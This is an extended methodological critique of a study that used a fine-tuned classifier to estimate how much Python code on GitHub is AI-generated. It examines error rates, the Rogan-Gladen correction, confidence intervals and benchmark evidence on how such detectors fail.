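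"Average Rate of True positives" is not a standard term, and the main text in *Science* doesn't define it. It could mean the true positive rate, in which case the classifier flags 95% of AI-generated functions. It could also mean average precision, since it appears beside the ROC AUC, as average precision does in the preprint. But the preprint's figure is 0.9685, which rounds to 97%, not 95%, so in that case the result changed between the versions, perhaps because the researchers retrained the classifier or tested it on other functions.

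Neither the preprint nor the main text in *Science* gives the false positive rate or the threshold. The preprint's methods section has symbols for both error rates but no values. A natural threshold would be 0.5, above which the classifier's output for "AI" exceeds its output for "human". But one sentence in the preprint describes averaging the scores across functions, which would need no threshold. The average scores of the AI and human examples would then take the place of the two error rates.

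### Why the false positive rate remains open

Classifiers with a high ROC AUC can have very different false positive rates. Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each score 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written functions. Classifier A has only two scores, high and low. It gives the high score to 95 AI-generated functions and 3 human-written ones. Classifier B ranks 90 AI-generated functions above all the human-written ones, but spreads the other ten evenly among the 80 highest-scoring human-written functions. To catch 95 AI-generated functions, B's threshold must be halfway down those 80, so it also flags 40 human-written ones.

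| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC, with ties counted as half | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average precision | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| False positive rate when the true positive rate is 95% | 3% | 40% |

Classifier B has the higher average precision, but at this threshold it wrongly flags 13 times as many human-written functions as the other classifier. With a stricter threshold, B would catch 90 of the AI-generated functions without flagging any human-written ones. The false positive rate therefore depends on how the scores of human-written and AI-generated functions overlap and where the researchers set the threshold, and the reported results don't show either one.

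The two classifiers are the extreme cases for a ROC curve that never gets steeper from left to right. For a more ordinary case, suppose the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, possibly after rescaling. A ROC AUC of 0.96 and a true positive rate of 95% then imply a false positive rate of about 20%. With a threshold halfway between the two peaks, the classifier would catch 89% of AI-generated functions and wrongly flag 11% of human-written ones. These figures are only illustrative, because softmax scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, and the two groups' scores may overlap differently.

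Any measured rate also has sampling error. If the classifier flagged 40 of 800 human-written test functions, the measured false positive rate would be 5%, but the true rate for functions of that kind could easily be anywhere from 3.5% to 6.5%.

Other researchers could calculate both error rates from the labels and predictions in the replication files. But according to *Data from*, the file that holds them has no column marking which functions the classifier was trained on. If the file includes those functions, error rates calculated from all of it would be too low, because the classifier had already learned their labels. Another file holds the counts behind the score charts in section S2 of the supplement, and these counts could show how the error rates change with the threshold.

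### How the researchers split the data

The researchers saved ten versions of the model during training and kept the one that did best on the evaluation set. They then apparently reported results on the same set. The preprint calls these results "out-of-sample", which is correct in that the classifier had not trained on those functions, but the researchers had used them to choose which version to keep.

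Choosing the best of the ten versions on the evaluation set makes the results look slightly too good, because some versions score higher partly by luck. If the versions were equally good and their luck were independent, the best of ten would on average score about 0.007 too high in ROC AUC. The real versions came from one training run and were tested on the same functions, so their luck was largely shared and the inflation was probably smaller. A separate set for the final test, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, would have avoided the problem.

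The random 80/20 split may also have separated human-written functions from their AI counterparts. Nothing in the preprint indicates that the researchers kept the pairs together. If they split the set function by function, about 32% of the pairs would have been divided between training and evaluation, and about 80% of the functions in the evaluation set would have had their counterpart in the training set.

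Splitting a pair between the training and evaluation sets tends to lower the classifier's results, because the two versions have opposite labels. Overlap between training and test data usually inflates results, because a model can recognize what it was trained on. Suppose the classifier trained on a human-written function that converts temperatures for a particular brand of weather station. If it memorized the brand's name as a sign of human code, it would be more likely to mistake the AI version in the evaluation set for human code too. The effect is probably modest, because the training data would include both versions for two thirds of its tasks, and the classifier would learn from these that the task doesn't reveal the label.

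Near-copies with the same label in both the training and evaluation sets would raise the results. If the researchers kept both copies of the 164 HumanEval solutions, about 50 functions in the evaluation set, only about 3% of it, had a copy in the training set. Programmers also copy functions from one project to another, and a random sample from GitHub can include several functions by the same person. If the researchers generated more than one AI version of some functions, those versions would also resemble each other. Splitting by project and keeping all versions of a task together would have prevented most of this overlap.

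None of these flaws is likely to explain much of the ROC AUC of 0.96. A larger limitation is that the evaluation functions came from the same sources as the training functions, including the same three OpenAI models. *AICD Bench* warns that impressive results under such controlled conditions show little about how a detector performs elsewhere.

### Tests on newer models

Daniotti et al. report in *Science* that the classifier also "correctly identifies" code by language models released after their data collection ended. The files in *Data from* list four models: Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI. The main text gives no separate accuracy for any of them.

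Two of the four models, Claude and DeepSeek, come from companies other than OpenAI, which makes the test more demanding. If the classifier had learned only the patterns of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it should have had trouble recognizing code from the other two. It did recognize their code, which suggests that language models share some coding patterns regardless of who built them, perhaps because companies trained them on similar code and to give similarly tidy answers.

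But the test has limited bearing on the 29% estimate, because the sample of GitHub code ends in December 2024. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o3 came out in 2025, so they can't have written any of it, and DeepSeek-V3 came out in the last week of December 2024. The models that matter most for the estimate are those that programmers used from 2021 to 2024, including Codex in the early versions of Copilot, and later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these are in the file list. Since the classifier did well on models from both before and after GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it probably recognized much of their code too. This is less certain for Codex, which is older than all the models in the tests and mostly continued code that a programmer had begun.

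A test on AI-generated code also measures only the true positive rate, so it can't show whether the classifier flags more human-written code from 2025 than from 2018.

Results from other detectors give some reason to expect that some models' code is easier to detect than others'. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Rahman's comparison of four models, trained a separate classifier for each. On single functions, these classifiers scored 0.96 for GPT-3.5 but 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to *From Observation to Explanation* (2026). They relied on software metrics and were probably weaker than a fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, so the gap may be smaller for Daniotti and colleagues' classifier. Still, GPT-3.5 was one of the three models that generated their AI examples. If its code is unusually easy to recognize, it raised their ROC AUC, and the classifier would score lower on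 a mixture of the models in use in 2024.

### Tests on real conversations

For a more realistic test, Daniotti et al. used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. They report that the classifier also recognized code from these conversations, "albeit with somewhat lower accuracy". They don't give the size of the drop in the main text, and it is unclear from the wording whether it also applies to the newer models.

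The WildChat files cover GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, with two sets of scores for each model. Their names end in "assist" and "synth", which probably stand for the assistant's real answers and for synthetic code like that in the labelled set. If so, the comparison is a good one. The researchers had used both models for their AI examples, so unfamiliarity with the models can't explain much of the drop. The way people ask for code is a more likely cause, and it also applies to the AI-generated functions on GitHub.

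Part of the drop may come from how the test code was labelled. When a user pastes in a 30-line function and asks ChatGPT to correct one line, most of the answer is the user's own code. If the researchers labelled all of ChatGPT's output as AI-generated, a low score for that answer counted as an error, even though "human" would describe the code better. The study's rule of excluding GitHub functions with few changed lines would remove many such cases.

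In other respects, AI-generated code is easier to detect in WildChat than on GitHub, because WildChat records ChatGPT's code before users edit it and contains no Copilot suggestions. The true positive rate on GitHub is therefore probably lower than in the WildChat test, where it was already lower than on the labelled set. If the researchers corrected their estimate with the rate from the labelled set, they underestimated AI use.

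### Retraining

Daniotti et al. report that retraining the classifier on code from the newer models improved its performance further. The original classifier must therefore have missed some code that it could have recognized with better examples. The result is encouraging for continuing the measurement, but implies that the classifier needs new training data as models change. The researchers describe the retraining as an additional test and don't attribute the 29% to the retrained version.

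Retraining also changes the false positive rate, because a classifier that learns more varieties of AI code may start to flag human-written functions that resemble one of them. Anyone who uses a retrained version has to measure both error rates again, preferably with recent human code. Without it, the human functions would date from 2018 and the AI functions from 2025, a wider age gap than in the original labelled set.

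### Code from before AI tools

Hardly any AI-generated functions can have reached GitHub in 2019 or 2020, so the share of functions that the classifier flags in those years is almost exactly its false positive rate on real GitHub code. This measurement is better than the one from the labelled set because it uses far more than 800 functions and doesn't depend on how the researchers built or split their examples.

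The corrected estimate for these years shows whether the two measurements agree. Suppose the classifier flagged 5% of the human-written functions and 95% of the AI-generated ones in the labelled set. If it also flagged 5% of GitHub functions from 2020, the corrected estimate would be zero. If it flagged 8%, the estimate would be that AI wrote about 3% of functions in 2020, which can't be true.

The preprint's estimate for the US in 2020 is 0%, so the classifier passed the test. The estimate could also have fallen below zero, because the correction gives a negative result when the classifier flags fewer functions than expected. A chart in the preprint shows estimated AI use in 2019 by developers' length of experience on GitHub. Its scale runs from −4% to 8%, so no group's average was far from zero.

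*From Tokens to Files* (2026) describes a similar test that another team ran on its own detector, using 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. The team had set thresholds in advance to flag 1% of human-written files, and the detector flagged between 0.55% and 0.81%, depending on the method. An error rate from paired examples can thus apply well to real human code. But the same detector wrongly flagged 9% to 10% of short blocks of code and 17% of single lines, because smaller pieces of code contain less evidence. Functions are usually much shorter than files, so the low error rates for files may not apply to them.

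The check on 2019 and 2020 measures only false alarms. A classifier that never flagged anything would also produce a result of zero for 2020, but it would miss all the AI-generated code after that. The jumps in the US curve after the launches of Copilot and ChatGPT are some evidence that the classifier can recognize AI code, since one that couldn't wouldn't be expected to flag more functions at those times. However, the jumps don't show what share of the AI code it caught.

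The check also covers code written only one or two years after the human examples from 2018, while code from the end of 2024 was written six years after them. In those six years, more programmers began to use automatic formatters, and some may have picked up habits from ChatGPT's answers, such as writing a docstring for every function. If such changes made the classifier flag 8% of human-written functions in 2024 instead of 5%, the estimate for 2020 would still be zero, but the estimate for 2024 would be too high.

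Gradual changes in style are unlikely to account for most of the growth, because they can't easily explain sudden increases after product launches. They could still have added a slow rise. Imitation of ChatGPT is harder to separate from AI use, because it would have begun at the same time.

Nobody can repeat the check with ordinary GitHub code from 2024, because that code contains an unknown number of AI-generated functions. Repeating it would require recent functions that people are known to have written without AI, for example under observation or on computers without access to AI tools. A few thousand, written for real projects by programmers of varying experience, would be enough to measure the false positive rate for 2024 to within about a percentage point.

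## From flagged functions to the 29% estimate

In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues derive the formula that corrects the detection rate for the classifier's errors. The replication files for the *Science* version contain "corrected shares", so the researchers presumably used the same formula for that version.

### Deriving the correction

The classifier can flag a function for two reasons: AI generated it and the classifier caught it, or a person wrote it and the classifier raised a false alarm. The detection rate is the sum of these two parts. If *d* is the detection rate, *t* the true positive rate, *f* the false positive rate and *y* the adoption rate, then:

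```
d = t × y + f × (1 − y)
```

Mathematicians call this the law of total probability. The researchers get *d* by running the classifier on GitHub code, and *t* and *f* by running it on labelled functions. That leaves *y* as the only unknown. Collecting the terms that contain *y* gives *d* = *f* + *y* × (*t* − *f*), and solving for *y* gives the correction:

```
y = (d − f) / (t − f)
```

The detection rate would equal *f* if people wrote all the code and *t* if AI wrote all of it. The formula measures how far the detection rate is along the range from *f* to *t*. With a hypothetical true positive rate of 95% and false positive rate of 5%, a detection rate of 5% would mean that AI wrote none of the code, 50% that it wrote half, and 95% that it wrote all of it.

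The correction matters most when AI code is rare. At the same error rates, if AI writes 2% of functions, the classifier flags 6.8%, more than three times the true share. If AI writes 29%, the classifier flags 31.1%. If AI writes more than 50%, the classifier flags too few, because missed AI functions outnumber false alarms.

The balance point depends on the detector. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used the same formula with a detector that flagged 26.1% of add-ons as vulnerable. In a test on 200 add-ons, the detector caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and cleared 94.2% of the harmless ones. At those rates, misses and false alarms cancel out when about 25% of add-ons are vulnerable, so the correction raised the estimate only slightly, to 26.5%.

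### The Rogan–Gladen estimator and its assumptions

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, which they call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people who have the disease. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the idea back at least to Gart and Buck in 1966. Medical researchers usually write the formula with sensitivity, which is *t*, and specificity, which is 1 − *f*.

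The most demanding assumption is that the error rates measured on labelled functions also hold for the functions on GitHub. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues call such rates "transportable" in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. They think the largest barrier to using the estimator may be a lack of good information about the error rates.

The formula works just as well whether 2% or 60% of the functions on GitHub are AI-generated, even though the share in the labelled set is probably about half. But the classifier must flag human-written functions at the same rate on GitHub as in the labelled set, and it must do the same for AI-generated functions. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) expresses this condition as two equations, one for each group.

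The rates only have to match on average. The classifier could flag 2% of human-written web code and 8% of human-written data analysis code without biasing the estimate, as long as the labelled set and GitHub contain the two in the same proportions. If data analysis is more common on GitHub, the false positive rate is higher there than in the labelled set, and the estimate is too high.

The formula also assumes that every function is either human-written or AI-generated, but in practice it counts a mixture of the two as a fraction of an AI function. If the classifier flags 60% of the functions that AI drafted and a person then edited, each counts as (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.61 of an AI function. This weight comes from how often the classifier flags such functions, not from any definition of AI authorship.

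Finally, the two rates must differ. If the classifier flagged human and AI code equally often, the detection rate would be the same whatever AI's share was, and the formula would divide by zero. A small difference is also a problem, because the formula divides any error in the detection rate by *t* − *f*. An error of one percentage point grows to 1.1 points in the estimate when *t* is 95% and *f* is 5%, but would grow to 3.3 points if they were 60% and 30%.

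Edwards and colleagues point out that an estimate below 0% or above 100% shows that the error rates don't fit the data. This check is weak for the end of 2024 because, if the classifier flagged 31% of functions, any false positive rate up to 31% would still give an estimate between 0% and 100%.

### Counting flags or averaging scores

Researchers can calculate a detection rate by counting the functions that score above a threshold or by averaging all the scores. If five functions score 0.98, 0.90, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.02, a threshold of 0.5 flags three of them, or 60%, while the average score is 0.53. The function that scored 0.55 adds 1 to the count of flags but only 0.55 to the sum of the scores.

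An average score also needs correcting, because human-written functions don't all score 0 and AI-generated ones don't all score 1. This correction uses the average scores of the labelled AI and human examples in place of *t* and *f*. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* describes both methods and lists the same assumptions for each.

Daniotti and colleagues appear to average scores. Directly below the formula in the preprint, they write that it corrects the model's probabilities "when averaging such probabilities across functions", and one of their regression tables has a variable called "Mean AI Score (Rolling)". The replication files also describe the value for each function as a fraction from 0 to 1, which fits a score better than a flag. Averaging might also explain the "Average Rate of True positives" of 0.95 in *Science*, which could be the average score of the AI-generated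 test functions. However, the preprint defines the rates in the formula as relative frequencies of detection, which suggests counting flagged functions.

Using scores instead of flags probably makes little difference to the 29%, because softmax scores tend to lie near 0 or 1 and so nearly match the flags. But the three inputs must all be average scores or all be flag rates. For example, suppose human functions have an average score of 0.07 and AI functions 0.93, while the classifier flags 5% and 95% of them. If AI wrote 29% of the functions on GitHub, their average score would be about 0.32. Correcting that with the average scores gives 29%, but using the flag rates gives 29.9%. The same mix-up would give an estimate of about 2% for 2020, so the preprint's 0% for that year is some evidence that the researchers avoided it.

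The two methods also respond to different changes in code. If new programming habits raised the score of a typical human-written function from 0.02 to 0.10, the average would rise, but the number of flags wouldn't change. If some functions moved from 0.45 to 0.55, the number of flags would rise much more than the average. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* notes that scores can carry more information than flags, but that the benefit depends on how good the scores are.

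### How the estimate changes with the error rates

As an illustration, take a detection rate of 31%, a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%:

```
y = (0.31 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.26 / 0.90 = 0.289
```

The result, 28.9%, is close to the published estimate. But the classifier may make more mistakes on GitHub than on the labelled functions. The table shows the adoption rate that the same 31% detection rate implies under different error rates.

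| True positive rate on GitHub | False positive rate on GitHub | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 28.9% |
| 80% | 5% | 34.7% |
| 95% | 10% | 24.7% |
| 80% | 10% | 30.0% |

The reported 28.9% assumes that the classifier catches 95% of AI code and wrongly flags 5% of human code, as it did in testing. If it catches only 80% of AI code on GitHub, AI wrote 34.7% of the functions, and the estimate is too low. If it still catches 95% but wrongly flags 10% of human code, AI wrote only 24.7%, and the estimate is too high. When both rates are worse, the two errors partly cancel out, leaving the estimate off by only about one point in this example.

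An error in the false positive rate changes the estimate more than an equal error in the true positive rate. Near an adoption rate of 29%, raising the false positive rate by one point lowers the estimate by about 0.8 points, while lowering the true positive rate by one point raises it by about 0.3. The false positive rate has the larger effect because it applies to the 71% of functions that humans wrote. When AI writes 5% of functions, the effects are about 1.1 and 0.06 points, so the early part of the US curve depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. Once AI writes more than half of all functions, the true positive rate matters more.

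The same calculation can also show how wrong the rates would have to be to change the result substantially. If the classifier flags 31% of functions and catches 95% of AI code, AI's share would be 20% if the false positive rate were 15%, three times the assumed value. With a false positive rate of 5%, AI's share would be 40% if the classifier caught only 70% of AI code. Moderate errors could therefore move the estimate by several points, but AI code would be rare only if the error were very large, and the false positive rate would have to be 31% for there to be no AI code at all.

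### Why totals can be right when single labels are wrong

The classifier can be unreliable on individual functions even when the corrected total is accurate. If AI generated 5% of 2,000 functions, and the true positive rate is again 95% and the false positive rate 5%, the classifier flags 95 of the 100 AI-generated functions and 95 of the 1,900 human-written ones. A flagged function is therefore equally likely to be AI-generated or human-written. Yet the 190 flagged functions are 9.5% of the total, which the formula corrects to the true share of 5%.

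If AI generated 29% of the 2,000 functions, the classifier flags 551 of 580 AI-generated functions and 71 of 1,420 human-written ones. About 89% of the flags are now correct, although the classifier is the same. In general:

```
precision = t × y / d
```

A flag on a function from 2021 is therefore much weaker evidence than a flag on one from late 2024. Even at the end of 2024, about one flag in nine would be wrong.

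The total can be accurate because it depends on how many functions the classifier mislabels, not on which ones. In the example with 29%, the classifier wrongly flags 71 human-written functions and misses 29 AI-generated ones, so it flags 42 too many. The formula removes this surplus without identifying any of the 100 mislabeled functions.

The number of false alarms also varies by chance, but proportionally less in larger samples. Among 1,420 human-written functions, the classifier might flag 60 or 80 instead of the expected 71. Among 710,000, the expected number is 35,500, and the actual number would usually be within about 1% of that if mistakes on different functions were independent.

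### What the confidence intervals cover

The charts of AI use in both versions of the study show 95% confidence intervals. If researchers repeated a study many times with new random samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. This holds only if the calculation includes all the important sources of error.

For a corrected share, chance enters in three places. The functions from GitHub are a sample, and so are the AI-generated and human-written functions used to measure the two error rates. According to *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), which uses the same estimator to study how many people have antibodies against the coronavirus, the variance therefore has three parts. Edwards and colleagues give the formula, which looks like this in the notation used for the study of code:

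```
variance of y = [ d(1 − d)/n + y² × t(1 − t)/m + (1 − y)² × f(1 − f)/r ] / (t − f)²
```

Here *n* is the number of GitHub functions, *m* the number of AI-generated test functions and *r* the number of human-written ones. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With the rates from the worked example, about 800 test functions of each kind (20% of the labelled set) and 100,000 functions from GitHub, the margins are:

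| Source of uncertainty | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sample of GitHub functions | ±0.3 |
| Measurement of the true positive rate | ±0.5 |
| Measurement of the false positive rate | ±1.2 |
| All three together | ±1.3 |

The false positive rate is by far the largest source of uncertainty. Ten times as many human-written test functions would cut the total margin from 1.3 points to about 0.7, while ten times as many functions from GitHub would barely reduce it. Measuring the false positive rate on 800 functions would add about 0.5 points of uncertainty either way if the rate were 1%, and about 1.7 if it were 10%. Averaging scores instead of counting flags can make these margins smaller, because a score between 0 and 1 never varies more than a yes-or-no flag with the same average.

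A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows how uncertain a small test sample can make the corrected estimate. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so a 95% interval would run from below zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 women without HIV.

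The margin of 0.3 points for the GitHub sample is probably too small, because the formula treats functions as independent. A developer who uses AI for one function is likely to use it for others. In the extreme case, the classifier would flag all or none of each developer's functions. If 10,000 developers had each written ten functions, the 100,000 functions would then contain only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, and the margin would be ±1.0 points. For France, with 2,000 developers per year, the same assumption gives about ±2.1 points. The true margins are likely smaller than these, but researchers need to account for this grouping when they calculate an interval.

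It isn't clear whether the published intervals account for the grouping of functions by user or for uncertainty in the error rates. In *Science*, Daniotti et al. state that they clustered standard errors by user in the chart that compares groups of developers and shows the estimated effects of AI use. The caption of the main adoption chart has no such note, and the preprint's methods section doesn't explain how the researchers calculated the intervals for the adoption curves. The replication files describe the standard errors for countries only as "standard error on share".

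The intervals probably cover only sampling error in the GitHub functions. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues argue that estimates for whole countries will be relatively precise because they draw on many functions. Analysing more functions does reduce sampling error, but it doesn't reduce errors in *t* and *f*. Other researchers can check whether the intervals include those errors by looking at the standard errors in the country file. If the false positive rate was about 5% and the researchers measured it on 800 functions, uncertainty in that rate alone would add a standard error of at least 0.6 points to any estimate up to 29%. A smaller standard error in the file would show that the published figure leaves out this uncertainty.

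If it does, the US estimate could be roughly one percentage point higher or lower. The estimate fell by about that much between the June 2025 preprint, which reported 30.1%, and the *Science* paper, which reported 29%. The researchers also changed the sample from 31 million functions to 5 million, so new error rates are only one possible explanation for the drop.

An error in *t* or *f* also biases the estimates for all years in the same direction, whereas sampling error can push one year's estimate up and the next year's down. If the false positive rate is set too low, the whole curve is too high, even if it is smooth and its intervals are narrow.

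Code written before AI coding tools were available can reduce this uncertainty. If the preprint's 0% for 2020 is correct to the nearest percentage point, the false positive rate the researchers used was within about half a point of the classifier's actual rate on GitHub code from that year. If that rate stayed the same until 2024, it would contribute about 0.4 points of uncertainty instead of 1.2. The researchers could also have used the detection rate for 2019 and 2020 as *f*.

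The intervals could easily include the remaining uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a study in which GPT-5.4 judged whether comments by different peer reviewers were similar. The researchers measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs of comments, then ran a simulation 10,000 times. Each run drew a new random sample of the papers under review and new values for both error rates, then applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The interval was the middle 95% of the results. For the study of code, each run would draw a new sample of developers instead of papers.

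Even these intervals assume that the error rates measured on the test pairs apply to all 65,704 pairs in the main analysis, which the authors list as a limitation. An interval for the 29% estimate that included all three sources of chance variation would depend on the same assumption.

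## Where detection can fail on real GitHub code

The 29% estimate is right only if the classifier makes mistakes on GitHub about as often as it did on the labelled functions. On GitHub, developers edit AI code, mix it with their own, and use AI models that wrote none of the training examples. The classifier is likely to miss more AI code in these cases, which lowers the estimate. Human programming style has also changed since 2018, and some projects look unlike anything in the labelled set, so the classifier is likely to mistake more human code for AI code, which raises the estimate.

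No independent test of this particular classifier is known, but several research teams have tried similar detectors on unfamiliar code.

### How benchmarks test detectors

These teams built benchmarks, which are collections of labelled code with fixed rules for training and testing. In *CodeMirage*, Hanxi Guo and colleagues (2025) used a procedure similar to that of Daniotti and colleagues. A language model summarized each human-written file, and a model then wrote a new file from the summary. *Droid* introduced DroidCollection, which covers ordinary GitHub code, solutions to programming contests, and code from research projects. *AICD Bench* extends that collection, and *HybridCodeAuthorship* labels the author of each line. *Droid*, *AICD Bench* and CoDet-M4, a dataset and detector from 2025, share a lead author, so their results are not fully independent.

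| Benchmark | Size | Languages | AI models | What detectors judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDet-M4 | 501,000 samples | 3 | 5 | Functions |
| *CodeMirage* | 210,000 files | 10 | 10 | Whole files |
| *Droid* | 1.06 million samples | 7 | 43 | Samples of 6 to 300 lines |
| *AICD Bench* | 2.05 million samples | 9 | 77 | Samples of 6 to 300 lines |
| *HybridCodeAuthorship* | 10,488 files | Python only | 3 | Single lines and short passages |

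Most of the results are F1 scores, which combine precision with the true positive rate:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)
```

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. In the earlier example with 200 functions, the classifier had a precision of 95% and a true positive rate of 90%, which gives an F1 of 0.92. With 1,000 functions, only 100 of them from AI, the same error rates give a precision of 67% and an F1 of 0.77. F1 scores therefore can't replace the two error rates in the correction formula. *Droid* and *AICD Bench* calculate F1 separately for each class, such as human and AI, and average the results.

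A detector's low benchmark score also matters less for the study than it would for a teacher who suspects a student of cheating. Guo and colleagues call current detectors impractical because they catch far less AI code when the threshold is set to flag only 1% or 10% of human code. Daniotti and colleagues don't need such a strict threshold, because their formula corrects for false alarms, provided that the error rates from the labelled set also hold on GitHub. The most relevant benchmark results are therefore the drops in performance from familiar to unfamiliar code, which show that error rates change.

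### Edited and mixed code

The classifier loses cues when a programmer shortens the names in an AI-written function or deletes its docstring. The study's labelled set contains no examples of such editing and no functions that people and AI wrote together.

*Droid* describes purely AI-generated code as rare in practice, and its collection includes code that mixes human and AI work. In some samples, a model completed a program after a person had written the first 10% to 85% of the lines. In others, a model filled a gap in the middle or rewrote the human code. The researchers tested a fine-tuned CodeBERT, the design that Daniotti and colleagues followed, on Python. It scored 0.95 when it only had to separate human code from AI code, but 0.79 when it also had to recognize mixtures as a separate class. The researchers' own detector, DroidDetect, scored 0.99 and 0.94 on the same two tasks.

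Those scores don't show whether a classifier with only two labels would label mixed code as human or AI. *AICD Bench* gives some indication. Its best detector for mixed code could label samples as human, AI, hybrid or "adversarial", meaning AI code made to look human. Many of the hybrid samples were human programs rewritten by a Llama model. The detector labelled 58% of the hybrid samples as AI, 39% as hybrid and 2% as human. Code that AI has thoroughly rewritten may therefore count as AI-generated in the study, even if a person wrote the original. This is only rough evidence, because the test covered nine languages and the detector, unlike the study's classifier, had trained on hybrid examples.

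Short AI passages inside human code are harder to find. *HybridCodeAuthorship* started with 4,814 Python files written before capable AI models arrived. Three models each chose passages in these files, replaced them with comments describing their purpose, and wrote new code from the comments. At least one model succeeded on 4,196 files, and AI wrote 17% of the lines in the resulting versions. The researchers then tested two detectors on single lines and on chunks, which are runs of consecutive lines by the same author.

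AIGCode Detector had the best F1 scores, 0.56 by line and 0.48 by chunk. It makes small changes to a piece of code and checks how much less predictable the code becomes. Both scores were on lines that the benchmark classes as trivial, such as comments, docstrings and brackets. On the other lines, its best scores were 0.53 and 0.44.

The best chunk result had an F1 of 0.48, a precision of 0.54 and a true positive rate of 0.56. The F1 of a single class always lies between its precision and true positive rate, so these scores are probably averages over the human and AI classes. If so, guessing would give a true positive rate of 0.5, and the best detector was only slightly better. DroidDetect caught 98% or 99% of the AI lines, but it did so by flagging almost everything, and only 2% to 27% of the lines it flagged came from AI.

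The study avoids this failure because its classifier was trained on whole functions and classifies whole functions. DroidDetect was trained on longer samples but had to classify single lines, which contain very little evidence. Its result still shows that researchers can't yet reliably handle mixed functions by counting the lines that AI wrote.

Developers may also ask AI to imitate their own style. *Droid* tested an extreme version of this. About half of its disguised samples came from models prompted to write like a human, and the rest from models the researchers had trained to prefer human-like code. The fine-tuned CodeBERT caught 55% of the disguised code and wrongly flagged 3% of human code. DroidDetect, which was trained on disguised examples, caught 92%. Few people on GitHub have a reason to hide their use of AI, so the study's detection rate is probably far higher than 55%. But asking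 AI to follow a project's conventions could still make its code somewhat harder to detect.

The results for lighter changes are more reassuring. Guo and colleagues had AI models paraphrase AI-generated files by renaming variables, changing the layout, rewriting parts of the logic and adding redundant code. For models that don't reason at length before answering, including GPT-4o-mini, this barely changed the average detection score. However, a person's edits could remove more of the AI's style than these AI-made changes did.

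How mixed code affects the 29% estimate depends on what counts as AI-generated. If a function counts whenever AI wrote part of it, the mixed functions that the classifier misses make the estimate too low. If it counts only when AI wrote most of it, the classifier makes the estimate too high when it flags human-written functions that AI just tidied up. Human edits to AI-written functions lower the estimate under either definition.

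### AI models absent from training

Daniotti and colleagues used three models for their AI examples, all from OpenAI. A classifier can learn patterns specific to OpenAI's models, such as a stock phrase in docstrings, and then miss code from other models that lacks those patterns.

Guo and colleagues trained ten detectors on code from one model at a time and tested them on code from the nine others. Fine-tuned detectors like the study's had the best scores overall, but their scores fell more than those of other types when the code came from an unfamiliar model, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. According to *AICD Bench*, the better ones still had F1 scores above 0.80 on unfamiliar models and paraphrased code. The study's classifier had the advantage of training on code from three models instead of one, and on about 3,200 human-written functions in a single language, compared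 with 700 human-written files per language in *CodeMirage*.

GPT-4o-mini was the easiest of the ten models to detect, and it is one of the three models in the study's labelled set. Gemini 2.0 Pro and Qwen 2.5 Coder were among the harder ones. If GPT-4o-mini wrote a large part of the AI examples, the measured true positive rate was probably higher than the rate for the mixture of models that developers used.

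*AICD Bench* found much larger differences in a test where detectors had to name the company or family of models behind each sample, or label it human. The best detector, ModernBERT, recognized 99.6% of human code. The table shows how often it mistook AI code for human code:

| Family of models | Share labelled human |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) | 0.6% |
| Gemini | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek | 14.5% |
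| Llama | 19.3% |
| StarCoder | 47.6% |

OpenAI's code was easy to detect partly because the test included only two of its models, so the detector had little variety to learn. The test included no Claude models. The detector also assigned each sample one of 12 labels, and it might have missed less AI code with only two, human and AI.

The StarCoder result is most relevant to the early part of the US curve. *AICD Bench* suggests that StarCoder's code looks human because the models were trained mostly on open-source code written by people, and because several were not trained further to act as assistants. Codex, the early Copilot model, was also trained on GitHub code. If its code resembled human code in the same way, the study missed more AI use in 2021 and 2022 than at the end of 2024.

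By 2024, the larger risk came from models made by companies other than OpenAI. Still, most of the AI code in the sample probably came from OpenAI's models, because ChatGPT runs on them and GitHub didn't let Copilot users choose other companies' models until the end of October 2024. Some developers were already using Claude in other editors, though. The study's own tests on newer models, including one Claude model, also suggest that training on one company's models helps the classifier detect code from another's. Unfamiliar models therefore lower the estimate for late 2024, but probably by less than the *CodeMirage* results alone suggest.

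### Human style since 2018

Many Python projects now run a formatter, a program that rearranges code into a standard layout. Black, a popular formatter released in 2018, changes most single quotes to double quotes and breaks up long lines. It would change `''` in the human-written `avg_temp` to `""`, which the AI version already uses. Type hints such as `list[int]`, which state what kind of data a function expects, have also become more common. Both changes can lead a detector to mistake human code for AI code if the newer forms are more frequent in the AI examples. Formatters also change AI code, but usually less if the model already writes in a similar style, so the gap between the two groups would shrink mostly because human code had become more like AI code.

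Type hints and formatters spread gradually, while imitation of AI could have grown quickly after ChatGPT's launch.

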